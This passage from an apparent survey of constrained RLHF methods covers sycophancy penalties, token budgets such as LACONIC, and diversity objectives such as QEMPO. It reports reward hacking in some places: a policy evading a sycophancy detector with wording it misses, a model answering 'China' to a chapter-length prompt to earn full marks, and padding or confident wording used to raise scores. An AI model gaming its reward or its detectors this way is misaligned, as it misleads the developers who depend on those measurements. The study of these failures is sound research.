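All these penalties depend on detecting agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that users often only imply their beliefs, that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that training can exploit a detector's systematic errors. Training can exploit these errors even if the detector is accurate on ordinary responses. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 responses, or 92 percent, but nobody had optimized those responses against it.

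Suppose a detector catches nine out of ten agreeing responses and misses those with one particular wording, such as praise for the user's reasoning followed by a vague reservation. As before, 30 percent of the base policy's responses agree, and the rewards are 1.0 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. The developer subtracts 0.5 from every response that the detector flags, which would be the right penalty if the detector were perfect. The ideal policy then behaves as follows:

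| Optimization strength β | Agreement the detector counts | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% |
| 4 | 23% | 41% |
| 8 | 10% | 73% |

Responses with wording the detector misses make up only 3 percent of the original responses, but they keep their full reward, so strong optimization makes them dominant. The detector's count falls steadily as the real problem gets worse. Adjusting the penalty during training wouldn't help, because the count is already below the cap. At β = 8, relaxing the penalty until the count returned to 27 percent would raise actual agreement to 78 percent.

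A detector can also make the opposite error and flag polite corrections as agreement. The penalty then pushes the model toward blunt corrections. A separate check can catch either error, but it has to use responses from the current policy, because the wording that becomes common during optimization was rare in the base policy's responses.

Another option is a reward that doesn't need a detector. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sample a group of responses to a true-or-false question on which the user has stated a view. In each response, the model answers the question and predicts what share of the other responses will answer "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted, and a prediction gets a higher reward if it is accurate. If 60 percent of the responses answer "true" when the typical prediction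 was 40 percent, each "true" answer gets log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for being more common than predicted.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a very large group of responses, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one. The proof assumes that each response acts like a rational agent with private evidence about what the model believes. Because the reward favors the model's own belief, it can't correct the model's existing misconceptions.

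In the main test, training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from the user from 23 to 4 percent, and raised its accuracy under that pressure from 80 to 93 percent. The reward did about as well as training on known correct answers, although it used considerably more computation than earlier methods based on supervised fine-tuning. But the lower rate of changed answers could mean that the model gives less weight to the user's view or that it holds its own answers more firmly. Telling the two apart would require measuring how strongly the user's view pushes the model.

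## Limiting response length with a constraint

Length is much easier to constrain than sycophancy because a program can count tokens exactly. Developers also have good reason to monitor it, since longer answers accounted for much of the apparent progress in early RLHF experiments.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD). They grouped the responses by length into 20-token bins and compared each bin's average reward before and after training. If the whole gain in reward came from longer answers, the average within each bin would stay the same.

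They also trained policies on length alone, with a reward of 1 − |length/target − 1| and targets of 120 to 250 tokens. The last two columns show how often simulated annotators preferred each policy's answers to the SFT model's.

| Data | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
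| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The share for Stack may be higher because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The annotators were language models, which may favor long answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight SFT answers won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-only policies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

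In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) found that rewarding only length raised the gold reward for 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. They note that the earlier runs had lasted at most 400 steps. Their reward also had no target length, which may account for some of the difference from those runs.

Singhal and colleagues then tried to limit response length during PPO. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and removing long outputs each cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The learned reward fell substantially, but the answers still won 45 to 49 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. An explicit length penalty was less reliable, and training with it failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

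### Taking length out of the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the preference for length before reinforcement learning began. Their reward model has two scoring heads on a shared network, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores has to predict the human comparisons, while an additional loss pushes length into its own head:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

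The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. At similar average lengths, both GPT-4 and human raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

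The quality head agreed with people on 82 percent of pairs when they preferred the longer answer, but on only 45 percent when they preferred the shorter one. Some of this gap may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more useful information, but a near-zero correlation with length doesn't prove that the preference for length is gone.

Later reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation between length and reward of 0.53 for a standard reward model and 0.47 for the best debiasing method it tested. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 in several models that their developers had trained to have no length bias. Ensembles don't solve the problem either; summaries in *Helping or Herding?* doubled in length despite their use.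 A constraint leaves the reward model as it is and limits length directly.

### A token budget with an adjustable price

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximize the task reward subject to an average token budget B:

maximize E[r] subject to E[L] ≤ B

where r is the reward for a response and L is its length. They use the Lagrangian method described earlier for proxy points, with one change. Each response has a cost that is zero up to the budget and rises in proportion to the excess:

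c = max((L − B)/B, 0)

The policy trains on r − λc, using GRPO. After each batch, the algorithm updates the multiplier from the batch's average length L̄ and keeps it between zero and a ceiling Λ:

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

Suppose the budget is 500 tokens, λ is 0.2, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A 750-token answer has a cost of 0.5, so it loses 0.1 and scores 0.9 if correct. If the batch averages 600 tokens and η is 0.01, λ rises to 0.202. If it averages 400 tokens, λ falls to 0.198. If the batch average stays under budget for long enough, λ reaches zero and training becomes ordinary GRPO.

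The ceiling on λ keeps long correct answers from scoring below short wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest a ceiling of B/(Lmax − B), where Lmax is the longest answer that training allows. With a budget B of 500 tokens and a maximum of 3,000, the ceiling is 0.2. At that value, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 5 and scores zero, the same as a short wrong answer.

The cost must not fall below zero, because otherwise an answer under the length limit would earn a bonus for every token saved. Without this floor, a ten-token answer in this example would gain almost 0.2 regardless of its content. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so if all of them were wrong, training would reinforce the shortest.

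Liu and colleagues observed such a collapse when they trained a small mathematics model without the cut-off. The average answer shrank to under 10 tokens, and accuracy during training dropped from 40 to 8 percent. The run later recovered, as expected from the update rule, which lowers λ while answers are under budget. Its final accuracy was almost the same as with the cut-off, so the main harm in this case was instability during training.

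The cut-off can also make the policy worse than the best policy within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, for an idealized version of the algorithm, the loss in accuracy is at most B/Lmax, the budget divided by the maximum length. This bound is weak in one of their main experiments, where a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 allow a loss of 50 percentage points.

### Results on mathematics problems

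The researchers trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and used a program to check the answers. The table shows accuracy and average response length across four benchmarks.

| Model and budget | Before training | GRPO alone | LACONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 2,000 | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens | 48.4%, 3,484 tokens | 50.3%, 2,462 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 1,500 | 46.7%, 9,940 tokens | 44.5%, 4,892 tokens | 44.6%, 2,914 tokens |
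| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | Not reported | 55.0%, 2,042 tokens | 52.2%, 1,096 tokens |

Compared with the starting models, LACONIC reduced token use by 52 percent on DeepScaleR, where accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, and by 71 percent on the DeepSeek model, where it fell by 2.1 points. But GRPO alone also shortened the answers considerably, probably because training allowed at most about 4,000 tokens per response. Compared with GRPO, adding the budget reduced token use by 29 percent on DeepScaleR and 40 percent on the DeepSeek model, with slightly higher accuracy.

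On Qwen3-8B, the budget shortened responses by 46 percent compared with GRPO but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. Well over half of that loss came from AIME, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy fell from 37.5 to 30.4 percent. On MATH, it fell by less than a point.

Responses were also shorter on questions outside mathematics. On three benchmarks of science, law-school admission and general knowledge questions, DeepScaleR used 44 percent fewer tokens after training with the constraint than after GRPO alone, and its accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

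Adjusting the multiplier also seems to help. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the adaptive version of DeepScaleR scored 47.1 percent with 1,643 tokens. A fixed multiplier of 0.05 gave similar lengths but only 41.5 percent accuracy, and two smaller values left the answers much longer. Liu and colleagues tried only these three fixed values, so a better one may exist. By contrast, the cap on flagged features in *IR3* did no better than a fixed penalty.

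A developer may know how accurate a model has to be but not how many tokens it needs. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) therefore constrains accuracy instead of length, making answers as short as possible while keeping accuracy above a minimum.

### Average budgets and limits on each answer

A budget on average length doesn't cap any single answer. Answers of 200 and 800 tokens average 500, so together they meet a 500-token budget and leave the multiplier λ unchanged. The 800-token answer still loses 0.12 if λ is 0.2, but nothing if λ is zero. The same budget would also allow one answer in twenty to have 5,000 tokens, as long as the others averaged about 263.

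The developer could instead update the multiplier with the average of the clipped costs. For the answers of 200 and 800 tokens, this average is 0.3, so the multiplier would rise. It would keep rising until it reached its ceiling or no answer exceeded 500 tokens, so the budget would become close to a limit on each answer.

Liu and colleagues constrained the average response length because hard problems need more tokens than easy ones. With a 2,000-token budget, DeepScaleR used 3,976 tokens per problem on AIME and 1,556 on MATH.

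A uniform length limit can substantially reduce accuracy on hard problems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with training under a fixed threshold of about 4,000 tokens. The threshold lowered accuracy from 41.0 to 32.5 percent on AIME, but only from 87.2 to 86.5 percent on an easier benchmark.

Whether a model meets an average length budget also depends on the mix of questions. DeepScaleR averaged 2,462 tokens across the four benchmarks, almost a quarter over its training budget, even though its average during training had stayed close to that budget. The evaluation used different problems and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. A developer who needs a guaranteed maximum still has to cut off generation at that length, which may leave an answer unfinished.

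### When answers become too short

Optimization can also make answers too short. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a dataset whose reward depends only on whether the response follows formal instructions, such as how often a word may appear, and not on whether it does what the user asked.

The median length of responses to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks. By step 390, 38 percent of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8.

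An upper limit on length would not have caught this, because these short responses would all have fit within a 500-token budget and incurred no penalty. Benchmarks built on similar formal checks would have missed it too, because the model's scores on two of them rose by 5 and 16 percentage points. Its score on a broader test of instruction following fell by about 2 points.

A minimum length would have flagged the short answers, but the policy could have met it by padding its answers. Some responses from the same run already repeated a single phrase at length, and one was mostly numbers in nested quotation marks, counting up past 400.

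Goldstein and colleagues had more success when they rewarded content. In LIFT-Train, their own dataset, a language model also checks whether each section covers what the prompt requires. Median length stayed between 389 and 534 words during training, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30. These tasks ask for whole documents, so longer responses are expected. But there was no collapse either in a version with prompts closer in form to IFTrain's, which suggests that the content checks kept responses from collapsing in length.

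Very short answers can also make other measurements look better. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, rewarded a model only for deciding correctly whether posts broke a policy. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors fell, largely because the model made fewer factual statements. Anyone setting a token budget should therefore compare errors per claim as well as per answer.

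### Length limits on chat preferences

A length limit is harder to judge when the reward comes from preferences about chat responses than in mathematics, where a correct answer remains correct when the explanation gets shorter. A shorter chat response may lose a comparison because it omits something useful or because the judge favors length. Comparing policies at equal average length, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

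LACONIC's experiments cover only tasks with checkable answers, and Liu and colleagues leave dialogue to future work. The ceiling on the multiplier also depends on wrong answers scoring 0 and correct ones scoring 1. A learned reward has no such scale, so a developer would have to find another way to set the ceiling.

Li and colleagues did test their own method on chat preferences. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they multiply the reward by

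1 / (1 + α · length/average length)

where the average covers the group of responses to the same prompt. With α = 1, a response of average length keeps half its reward, and one twice as long keeps a third. A response with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short, so this method removes the shortcut that unclipped penalties create. It needs rewards that are never negative, however, because shrinking a negative reward would favor the longer response.

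Qwen3-8B trained this way gained as much reward as under ordinary GRPO while using substantially fewer tokens. Its answers grew moderately longer at first, and the method then held their length down. This suggests that much of the extra length under ordinary GRPO wasn't needed to earn the reward. But the method sets no token budget, and a higher reward doesn't by itself show that people would prefer the answers.

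Shortening answers can also introduce new faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on chat prompts against a learned reward, with and without a fixed penalty per token. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, where it had to write its own answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty seems to have caused both problems.

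One explanation is that confident wording also raised the learned reward, and the policy relied on it more once length was penalized. A token budget could have the same effect while its multiplier is above zero, though Lamparth and colleagues tested only fixed penalties.

A review of 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training found that none of the papers reported enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another trait. The review recommends sampling responses from the policy after optimization and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

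## Preserving output diversity with a constraint

Detecting a loss of diversity requires comparing many responses, whereas length can be measured in just one. A policy could write the same excellent story every time, and a reward model that scores each story separately would rate every copy highly. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that standard RLHF training scores outputs individually, so diversity can collapse while the reward keeps rising. To preserve diversity with a constraint, a developer first has to choose a way to measure it.

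### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish two kinds of diversity. If D is any measure of how varied a set of texts is, then

within-prompt diversity = average over prompts of D(several responses to the same prompt)

across-prompt diversity = D(one response to each prompt)

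A model that tells a different joke about each subject, but always the same one about a given subject, has plenty of diversity across prompts and none within a prompt. Across-prompt diversity is low when the model writes in much the same way whatever the user asks.

Researchers use several measures for D. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and log 4, or 1.39 nats, if it chooses evenly among four. Distinct-phrase measures count the different word sequences in a set of responses, usually with a correction for length. Semantic distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, each turned into a vector by a separate network. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses, which ranges from 1 to 16 for 16 samples.

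Measures of output diversity can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that post-training made one model's stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Its distinct-phrase score on story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### What RLHF did to summaries

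Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to summarize Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in both phrasing and meaning, but the difference across posts was small. A third measure, which counts contradictions between responses, hardly differed between the two models.

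When the same reward model was used to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, across-prompt diversity stayed about the same or rose, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop in diversity after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, possibly because their measures work poorly on long answers.

They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which lowered both quality and within-prompt diversity. This is surprising, because a strong enough penalty should return the policy to the SFT model and its variety. By contrast, *SuperHF* (2023) replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised fine-tuning and reports that a strong penalty kept responses almost as varied as the base model's, with slightly lower reward. The effect of a KL penalty on diversity thus seems to depend on the training algorithm.

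### Losses at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every training stage. Its Think models learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and its Instruct models from a broader mix of data. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The table shows changes in semantic distance as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

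| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss came before preference training. A constraint that fully preserved diversity during DPO would have prevented a loss of 23 points in the Instruct models but only 4 in the Think models. The Instruct models' SFT stage started from the Think models' SFT checkpoint, and its broader data restored some of the lost diversity before DPO.

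The models that skipped SFT and DPO kept nearly all of their variety but were much less accurate. They scored 50 to 61 percent on grade-school math problems, while the final Think model scored 93 percent.

### Removing bad answers and losing good ones

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that makes fewer kinds of mistakes gives less varied answers. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the semantic distance among all 16 responses with the distance among the correct ones. On a test of formal instructions, 83 percent of the decline persisted among correct responses, so most of it did not come from eliminating mistakes. The share was 57 to 64 percent on math problems, 38 percent on one programming benchmark and under 10 percent on another.

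Narrowing also does harm when a model settles on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's most likely one, because the models had converged on the misconceptions the questions test for.

This method needs a way to check answers. For stories or political questions, nobody can simply delete the incorrect responses and measure what remains.

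### Why closeness to the starting model doesn't keep outputs varied

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, begin with the same kind of problem as µ-PPO, staying close to the starting model while keeping the average reward at or above a floor R:

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[r] ≥ R

The Lagrangian is KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ(R − E[r]). Setting its derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

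log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + λ·r(x, y) + constant

so the solution is π₀(y|x)·e^(λr), rescaled to sum to one. This is the ordinary RLHF solution with λ = 1/β. Both objectives allow a policy to concentrate on a few high-scoring responses, and neither rewards it for covering all the good ones.

Suppose a starting model gives four equally likely responses, with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.

| Reward weight λ | Probabilities | Average reward | Entropy |
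|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.725 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 38%, 38%, 23%, 0.3% | 0.974 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 47%, 47%, 6%, 0% | 0.994 | 0.89 |

Removing the fourth response and keeping the others equally likely would give an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats, so almost all of the drop at λ = 5 comes from removing a bad answer. The further drop at λ = 20 comes mostly from losing the third response, which is nearly as good as the best, while the average reward rises by only 0.02.

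Training often weights the reward far more heavily than the KL penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) calculates that with β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, however weak the KL penalty, so an unusual correct solution remains less likely than an equally correct common one.

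*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the same reasoning to disagreements between people. If 80 percent of annotators prefer one of two responses that were equally likely before training, the reward gap is log 4. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the majority's choice become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so it almost never gives the response that the other 20 percent prefer.

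### Maximizing entropy above a quality floor

Pan and colleagues' method, QEMPO, reverses the objective. It makes the policy as varied as possible while requiring the average reward to match what RLHF would have achieved:

maximize H(π) subject to E[r] ≥ R

where H is entropy. The solution is e^(λr), rescaled to sum to one, and the starting model no longer appears in it.

In the example above, this changes nothing, because the policy closest to a uniform starting model is also the most varied one. The difference appears when the starting model is uneven. Suppose it gives the same four responses with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent:

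| Objective | Probabilities | Average reward | Entropy | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward weight 5 | 81%, 12%, 7%, 0.1% | 0.992 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Maximum entropy, same reward | 46%, 46%, 8%, 0% | 0.992 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The two best responses become equally likely at no cost in reward, but the policy has to move much further from the starting model.

This freedom is risky in a language model, because most possible texts are nonsense. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a policy that maximizes entropy over all of them depends on the reward to exclude the bad ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the starting model can help or hurt, depending on how good that model is.

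Their second version, QEMPO-KL, therefore adds a limit on KL. Its solution is

π₀^(λ₂/(λ₂+1)) · e^(λ₁r/(λ₂+1)), rescaled

where λ₁ is the multiplier on the reward floor and λ₂ the one on the KL limit. Raising π₀ to a power below one flattens the starting model's preferences. Pan and colleagues prove that this policy has at least as much entropy as RLHF's when λ₁/λ₂ = 1/β.

But the reward floor is RLHF's own reward and the KL limit is RLHF's own KL. The paper's first result is that RLHF's policy has the lowest KL of any policy with its reward, so no other policy can satisfy both constraints. Entropy can therefore rise only if the policy breaks one of them. With the paper's λ₂ of 2.5, entropy in the uneven example rises from 0.61 to 0.84, but the average reward falls from 0.992 to 0.983, below the floor.

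QEMPO-KL is also closely related to an earlier method. The KL penalty equals a cross-entropy term, which keeps the policy near the starting model, minus the policy's entropy. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives each part its own weight:

maximize E[r] + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π₀)

With α = (λ₂ + 1)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, SPL and QEMPO-KL have the same solution and the same training loss on preference pairs. The constrained formulation could still help if training adjusted the multipliers until the policy met the floor, but Pan and colleagues fix them by hand, so training does not enforce the floor.

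### Results on four chat models

The researchers trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For QEMPO, training maximizes

log σ((1/λ)·[log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)])

with 1/λ = 0.004. The RLHF baseline used the corresponding DPO loss with β = 0.01. For each opening question in MT-Bench, a two-turn chat benchmark, they sampled 16 responses, then sampled 16 more in the second turn. The diversity score averages variety in words, meaning and sentence structure. GPT-4o rated quality. Each cell gives diversity first, then quality.

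| Starting model | Before | RLHF | SPL | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3, 6.00 | 40.4, 6.30 | 42.7, 6.29 | 42.9, 6.54 | 42.5, 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3, 5.32 | 41.8, 5.68 | 43.6, 5.15 | 43.8, 5.82 | 44.1, 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3, 7.78 | 37.0, 7.90 | 40.8, 7.82 | 38.7, 7.92 | 38.3, 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5, 7.67 | 38.0, 7.80 | 37.2, 6.71 | 39.2, 7.84 | 39.7, 7.31 |

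QEMPO's outputs were 1.2 to 2.5 points more diverse than RLHF's on all four models, and their quality was at least as high. On the two larger models, the quality difference was within a standard deviation, so the safest conclusion is that the added diversity did not reduce quality. QEMPO-KL also increased diversity, but its quality fell below RLHF's on both Llama models. This is expected, because the theoretical quality floor does not hold for QEMPO-KL.

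SPL did very well on Qwen2.5-7B and badly on Llama-3.1-8B. Pan and colleagues blame SPL's separate treatment of entropy and cross-entropy. But QEMPO-KL trains on the same loss, so the difference between the two methods more likely comes from the choice of weights.

All four starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, and RLHF changed their diversity by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether QEMPO would prevent a large collapse like the one in Olmo 3.

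The theory also doesn't fully explain the gains. The proof that QEMPO has more entropy than QEMPO-KL requires λ to be no more than about 71 at the paper's settings, but λ was 250. At that value, the exact solution would make a response with a reward advantage of 0.1 about 70 billion (e²⁵) times as likely as another. For the RLHF baseline, the ratio would be 22,000 if both responses started out equally likely. The models trained for a single pass at a low learning rate, so they probably stayed far from the exact solution.

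### Useful variety or random variety

A policy can raise its entropy just by writing worse. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4, which makes each word less predictable, began a story normally and then broke down into fragments of code and made-up words. QEMPO's stable quality scores suggest it avoided this. Its diversity gains over RLHF were 1.1 to 3.8 points for wording but only 0.9 to 1.8 for meaning, so much of the added variety may be rephrasing.

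Mathematics provides a better test, because a new approach is useful if it solves a problem that the usual one doesn't. Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 12,000 math problems, with ten attempts at each. The objective there is proportional to

E[(r − average r)·log π] − (1/(2λ))·Var(log π)

The first term makes above-average responses more likely. The variance term penalizes differences in probability, so if two correct solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, training brings those values closer together.

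At first the reward collapsed because, when every attempt at a problem was wrong, the first term was zero and the policy could still improve the objective by varying its wrong answers more. The researchers then restricted the variance term to correct outputs, which stabilized training. In their sample code, the term applies only when all attempts at a problem are correct. This restriction protects quality in practice, but it isn't part of the constrained problem they solved.

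Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. QEMPO and RLHF scored about the same with a single attempt, but QEMPO did better than RLHF as k grew, especially on harder problems. Random noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so at least some of the added variety was useful.

Similar evidence is lacking for open-ended questions. Karouzos and colleagues warn that a model could keep its outputs statistically varied while dropping whole viewpoints. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes a more extreme mismatch in image generators, where entropy stayed constant during training while the pictures became visibly more alike.

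### A threshold for each response

QEMPO's floor applies to the average reward, so it still favors a response that scores 1 over one that scores 0.9. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for each response instead. Their method, MARA, picks the most likely response z above the threshold as an anchor and gives every other response y above it the reward

r(z) + β·(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The second term exactly offsets the starting model's preference for z, so all responses above the threshold become equally likely. In the uneven example, a threshold of 0.9 gives each of the three good responses a probability of 33 percent. Entropy rises to 1.10 nats, and the average reward falls to 0.97. GX-Chen and colleagues report that both quality and diversity improved in language models and in models that design molecules. But the developer has to decide which responses are good enough, and an error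 in the reward model can put a bad response above the threshold.

### Do ensembles or early stopping preserve diversity?

There appears to be no published test of whether reward-model ensembles preserve the variety of a policy's outputs. In the title of *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), "diverse" describes the reward models rather than the policy's outputs. The closest evidence is from *Helping or Herding?*, where half of all answers became lists despite the ensemble.

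In theory, an ensemble could help a little. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally good and equally likely responses 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.01, the policy favors that response by 22,000 to 1. Averaging five models with independent errors would typically shrink the gap to about 0.045, which still leaves odds of nearly 90 to 1. A penalty for disagreement could even reduce variety if the models disagree most about unusual responses.

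Early stopping has had more direct tests, though not with a reward learned from human preferences. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers. Between epochs 5 and 20, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent on two hard benchmarks, while the chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided that fall and lost only 0.4 points of single-attempt accuracy. But a rule that stops training when single-attempt accuracy drops would probably have let the run continue, so the developer would have to monitor diversity directly.

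Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can only narrow its range of solutions. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on hard benchmarks rose above the starting model's, a gain that early stopping could not produce.

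In supervised fine-tuning, stopping early has a clearer drawback. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that early checkpoints solved more problems over many attempts, while late ones were more accurate on a single attempt. A model that averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint did better on both measures than either one. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than an early-stopped model. The starting point matters because, as the paper proves in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't make a policy's good answers more varied than they were at the start.
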